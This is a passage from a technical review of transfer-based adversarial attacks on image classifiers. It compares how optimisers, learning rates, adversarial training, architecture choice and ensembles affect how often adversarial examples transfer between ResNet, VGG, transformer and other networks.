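Training VGG-11 with Adam made it 11.1 points harder to fool, averaged over the two sources, and 22.8 points weaker as a source, averaged over the two targets. About two thirds of the fall in transfer therefore came from the source. Almost all the benefit to the target disappears if the attacker also trains with Adam, since the two targets then differ by only 1.3 points. Training ResNet-18 with Adam made it 2.3 points easier to fool and 6.0 points stronger as a source.

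Ravikumar and colleagues decline to recommend an optimiser, because the effect depends on the architecture. They report that examples made on SGD networks transfer well to Adam networks but not the other way round, although ResNet-18 shows the opposite pattern under PGD. The asymmetry is largest under Carlini and Wagner's attack at κ = 30, where the transfer rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are 88.31% from SGD to Adam and 14.88% from Adam to SGD. But the changes that attack made to images had an average length of 0.991 on the SGD networks and 0.265 on the Adam networks, and this difference could explain most of the asymmetry.

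Studies of a network's own robustness don't settle which optimiser is safer against transfer. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) found SGD networks much more robust than Adam networks to random noise and adversarial perturbations on seven datasets. The distances in *TREND* are consistent with this. Adam moved VGG-11's decision boundary closer to ordinary images, from 0.240 to 0.201, yet the Adam version was harder to fool with transferred examples.

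The learning rate can also affect robustness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) varied it along with weight decay, momentum and batch size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to attacks that query the target by up to 28%.

They explain the contrast by smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient changes as the image changes. High learning rates tend to produce smoother networks. An attacker who queries a smooth network needs a larger perturbation to fool it, but transfer attacks work better against it because its gradients are more likely to match those of the attacker's source model, which is usually smooth too.

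Their theory gives an upper bound on the chance of transfer, with one term for the source and one for the target. The target's term is

r / [m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²]

Here r is the target's average loss on natural images, m is its smallest loss for a wrong label, B is a limit on the size of its gradient, S is the greatest similarity between the two networks' gradients, and σ is the target's curvature, which is higher when the network is less smooth. A lower S reduces the term, as Zimmer and Karame argue, but a higher σ increases it. Making the target less smooth therefore lowers this bound only if S falls enough to offset the higher σ. The experiments support their advice better than the bound does.

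This result matters for comparisons that use downloaded weights, because the original VGG recipe used a lower learning rate than the original ResNet recipe. That difference might make VGG networks harder to fool for a reason unrelated to their design. It can't explain *TREND*'s CIFAR results, because both families had the same learning-rate schedule there. Zimmer and Karame also cite their earlier work with Andreina, in which the optimiser and the architecture had only minimal effects on robustness. *TREND*'s results for VGG-11 are hard to reconcile with that.

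### Robust and standard versions of one architecture

Adversarial training changes a network much more than switching optimisers does. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested how well PGD attacks transfer between a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial examples made on the standard network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust network fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time.

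The attack was untargeted and took ten steps with a budget of 4/255, half of *TREND*'s. It used 500 ImageNet-style images that all the networks had labeled correctly, so the two rates correspond to 2 and 28 images. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked each network directly, PGD fooled the standard ResNet-50 on every image and the robust one on 32.2%. Six attacks designed to transfer did little better than transferred PGD, fooling the robust network on at most 2.2% of images and the standard one on at most 6.4%.

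Sharing an architecture is not enough for examples to transfer. But the experiment can't show how much of the low transfer came from the difference in training, because it did not include two standard ResNet-50s trained with different seeds. PGD transferred poorly in general at this budget. Examples from the standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard networks (one modern convolutional network and two transformers) only 1.4% to 3.6% of the time. The robust ResNet-50 was fooled on 5 to 16 fewer of the 500 images than those three networks.

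Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that robust networks share weaknesses even when their architectures differ. To compare targets, they divide each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. Adversarial examples from the robust ResNet-50 fooled a robust vision transformer 8.4% of the time, and a direct attack fooled it 42.0% of the time, which gives a normalised rate of 20%. The normalised rate against the standard ResNet-50 is only 5.6%. Normalising helps show which networks are alike, but a defender should look at the unadjusted rate, because a network that resists direct attacks gets a higher normalised rate for the same number of mistakes.

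### A comparison of 36 architectures

In a larger study, *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found much stronger transfer between robust networks. They started with 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers with standard ImageNet weights and adversarially trained a version of each. They used a fast method that updates the perturbation and the network's weights from the same gradient calculation, with perturbations that could change each pixel value by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale.

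For the transfer test, Awad and colleagues used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The untargeted attack could change pixel values by up to 16, eight times the limit in training. It used integrated gradients, which add up the gradients at several brightness levels between a black image and the original. They then measured the targets' accuracy on 2,000 altered images. The table gives the averages, with accuracy on unaltered images for comparison.

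| Source → target | Unaltered images | Under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard → robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust → standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust → robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarial training protected the targets well against standard sources but not against robust ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on similar visible features, such as an animal's head and legs, so a perturbation that disrupts these features affects many networks. The 13.2% makes the effect look slightly larger than it was, because the robust targets were less accurate to begin with. Robust sources reduced the accuracy of both kinds of target by almost the same number of percentage points.

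The difference in perturbation budget probably explains much of the contrast with Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who found that PGD examples transferred between robust networks only 5.8% of the time on average. Their attack allowed a quarter of the pixel change used in the 2025 study, and they argue that a budget of 16/255 can cause mistakes through general damage to the image. The attacks and networks also differed. A defender therefore can't assume that attacks with smaller perturbations will transfer between robust networks as often as they did in the 2025 study.

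In a rough comparison of the individual results, the source's training mattered more than its architecture. Robust convolutional targets averaged 9.0% accuracy when the attacks came from robust convolutional networks, 23.8% when they came from a robust vision transformer, and 46.7% when they came from standard convolutional networks. Changing the source's architecture still made a difference of about 15 points.

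When a standard target is closely related to the source, that similarity can outweigh the usual advantage of a robust source. Attacks from a standard DenseNet-121 reduced a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, while attacks from a robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%. Standard sources also did better between two EfficientNets and between two vision transformers. None of the 36 architectures was a VGG network, so the study doesn't show whether ResNets and VGG networks would respond differently to adversarial training.

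### Earlier work on how to train a source

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) showed that a little adversarial training makes a network a better source for transfer attacks. It tested targeted examples made on ResNet-50s that had been trained to resist perturbations of different Euclidean lengths. With a standard source, the strongest attack made VGG-16 return the chosen label 40.0% of the time and ResNet-50 V2 return it 15.3% of the time. With a source trained against perturbations of length 0.1, the rates rose to 78.8% and 64.5%.

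They think slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every standard network, while very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that standard networks depend on. This fits the drop to 62.4% and 59.5% when they trained the source against perturbations of length 1. But robustness is not a reliable guide to choosing among heavily defended sources. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by resistance to direct attack and found no consistent link between rank and how well their examples transferred.

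Stopping training early can also make a source model's adversarial examples transfer better. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and attacked it after every epoch. For all nine targets, which included ResNets and VGG networks, the examples that transferred best came from epochs 51 to 55, just after the learning rate fell.

Gubri and colleagues suggest that the best sources for transfer attacks lie in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect. The loss became flatter when the learning rate fell, then gradually sharper as training continued. Their experiments did not support the common explanation that early stopping helps because networks learn fragile features late in training. They trained sources on the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues, which contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features.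 Under the common explanation, early stopping should have helped a source trained on robust features and hurt one trained on non-robust features, or at least affected them differently, but transfer rose and fell in the same way for both.

Both studies are about training an effective source, not about which target a defender should choose. They matter for *TREND* because it kept the weights from the epoch at which each network did best on the validation images. If the timing of those epochs relative to a drop in the learning rate differed between architectures, that alone might have made some look like stronger sources than others.

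### The cost and benefit of avoiding ResNets

Ravikumar and colleagues advise defenders to avoid ResNets, but their VGG networks were less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a network labels a share a of ordinary images correctly, an attacker alters a share q of its inputs, and a share t of the attacks on correctly labeled images succeed. The network's overall accuracy is then

a(1 − qt)

With R for the ResNet and V for the VGG network, the VGG network is the better choice when

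q > (a_R − a_V) / (a_R t_R − a_V t_V)

This assumes that the ResNet is the more accurate network and loses more accuracy under attack. The following example uses the most accurate network of each family in *TREND*, with invented transfer rates of 70% for the ResNet and 60% for the VGG network. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's accuracy is 95.00% and the VGG network's is 91.34%, so the VGG network does better only if the attacker alters more than 31% of the inputs. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies are 77.45% and 66.04%, and the attacker would have to alter more than 78%. A defender who fears a single harmful mistake might still accept the lower accuracy, but it is a large loss for most uses.

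In *TREND*, VGG-19 is 5.0 points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ImageNet, and a defender who switches to it may gain no protection from transfer attacks. In later studies, adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 or a vision transformer fooled VGG networks more often than they fooled ResNet-50.

The advice also depends on column averages, which give every source the same weight. An attacker can choose the best source, and Ravikumar and colleagues recommend VGG networks to attackers. In the earlier invented example of equally weak targets, the average transfer rate was 75% against ResNets and 60% against VGG networks. If the attacker uses the best source for each target, the rates become 90% and 80%, so the apparent benefit of defending with a VGG network falls from 15 percentage points to 10. Attackers can also craft an example on several networks at once, which makes it more likely to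 fool another network. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used four source networks together and fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

Adversarial training can protect a model much more than switching to another architecture family, although it also lowers accuracy. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that it reduced the success rate of one strong transfer attack on ImageNet from 87.39% to 2.17%, with perturbations limited to 4/255. They also found that architecture and model size had little effect on robustness among networks with the same kind of defence. Using robust source models increased the attacks' success rate against robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points.

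The ResNet-152 results of Awad and colleagues allow a direct comparison of the drawback and the benefit. The first two rows of the table give the network's accuracies with different training.

| ResNet-152 | Unaltered images | Attacks from standard sources | Attacks from robust sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% | 24.3% | 14.5% |
| Adversarial training | 61.1% | 47.3% | 11.9% |
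| Change | −11.8 points | +23.0 points | −2.7 points |

Adversarial training has a net benefit against standard sources if the attacker alters more than about 34% of the inputs, but it never does against robust sources with this large budget. To benefit there, the defender would need to train with larger perturbations, which would probably reduce accuracy further, or have a reason to expect smaller attacks.

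For a defender who only wants a better standard network, newer designs look more attractive than VGG. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found vision transformers generally harder to fool with transferred examples than convolutional networks. In Awad and colleagues' tests, a large EfficientNetV2 was 11.6 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-152 on unaltered images. Under attacks from standard sources, it kept 51.5% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for ResNet-152 and 35.4% for ResNetRS-152, a revised version. These networks also differ in training, so the gains don't all come from architecture, but the defender doesn't have to give up accuracy on unaltered images to get them.

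### Ensembles with low mutual transfer

A defender can also use an ensemble. To fool three networks that decide by majority, an example usually has to fool at least two. If it fools each one with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of fooling at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.2, the formula gives 10%, half the rate for a single network. If the three networks always fail on the same examples, the rate stays at 20%. Combining networks that are each easy to fool can raise the rate, even if transfer between them is low. For p = 0.6, the formula gives 65%, compared with 60% for one network. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because two fooled networks may choose different wrong labels.

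Ravikumar and colleagues built ensembles from networks with low transfer rates between them, averaging each pair's rate over both directions. One of their best ensembles had three ResNet-18s, one using ordinary images and the others using images reduced to one or two bits per colour channel, which leaves two or four possible levels. This rounding removes a small perturbation unless the perturbation moves a value to a different level.

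At ε = 0.01, this ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as the ordinary ResNet-18, but only 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit network and 1.36 times as robust as the two-bit network. Rounding therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the ordinary network. The one-bit network is much less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 78.25% compared with 93.33%, which is one reason to combine it with others. Although *TREND* advises against ResNets, all three members of this ensemble are ResNets, and the low transfer came from how they process the input. *TREND*'s four-member ensemble adds a VGG-11 trained with Adam.

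The measured robustness of an ensemble depends on the attack. A common method averages the members' gradients, so one large gradient can determine the direction. Suppose three networks have gradients of 9, −1 and −1 for a pixel value. The average is positive, so the attack raises the value, which helps against only the first network. Ravikumar and colleagues average the signs instead. The signs are +1, −1 and −1, so their attack lowers the value, which helps against the other two. It succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as the common method. Both attacks use the gradients of the ensemble's own members, so they don't show how well the ensemble resists examples made on an outside network.

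A defender can train the members of an ensemble to differ instead of looking for networks that already do. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) tries to reduce the set of perturbations that fool several members at once. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) summarises three main methods, which make the members' gradients point in different directions, make the members disagree about the less likely labels, or train them to use different features. A defender can also mix architectures. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found generally low transfer between vision transformers and ResNets and proposed combining them. By this reasoning, a ResNet could be useful in an ensemble even if it is the weakest network on its own.

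Keeping networks different gets harder as their number grows. *What's in the box?!* (2021) trained sets of networks to share few adversarial examples. As the sets grew, protection against single-step attacks hardly changed, but protection against iterative attacks gradually declined. The paper also notes that stronger attacks greatly reduced the white-box robustness that an earlier diverse ensemble had shown.

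Combining different defences may not prevent shared weaknesses either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, programs that try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, ranging from simple blurring to diffusion models. Perturbations made through one purifier fooled the classifier 80.4% of the time on average when the target used a different one, including a test with no purifier. Part of this success came from knowing the classifier, because every test used the same ResNet-50, to which the attacker had access. But that access alone wasn't enough, since perturbations made through a simple blur fooled the classifier less than 10% of the time when the target used some of the diffusion purifiers.
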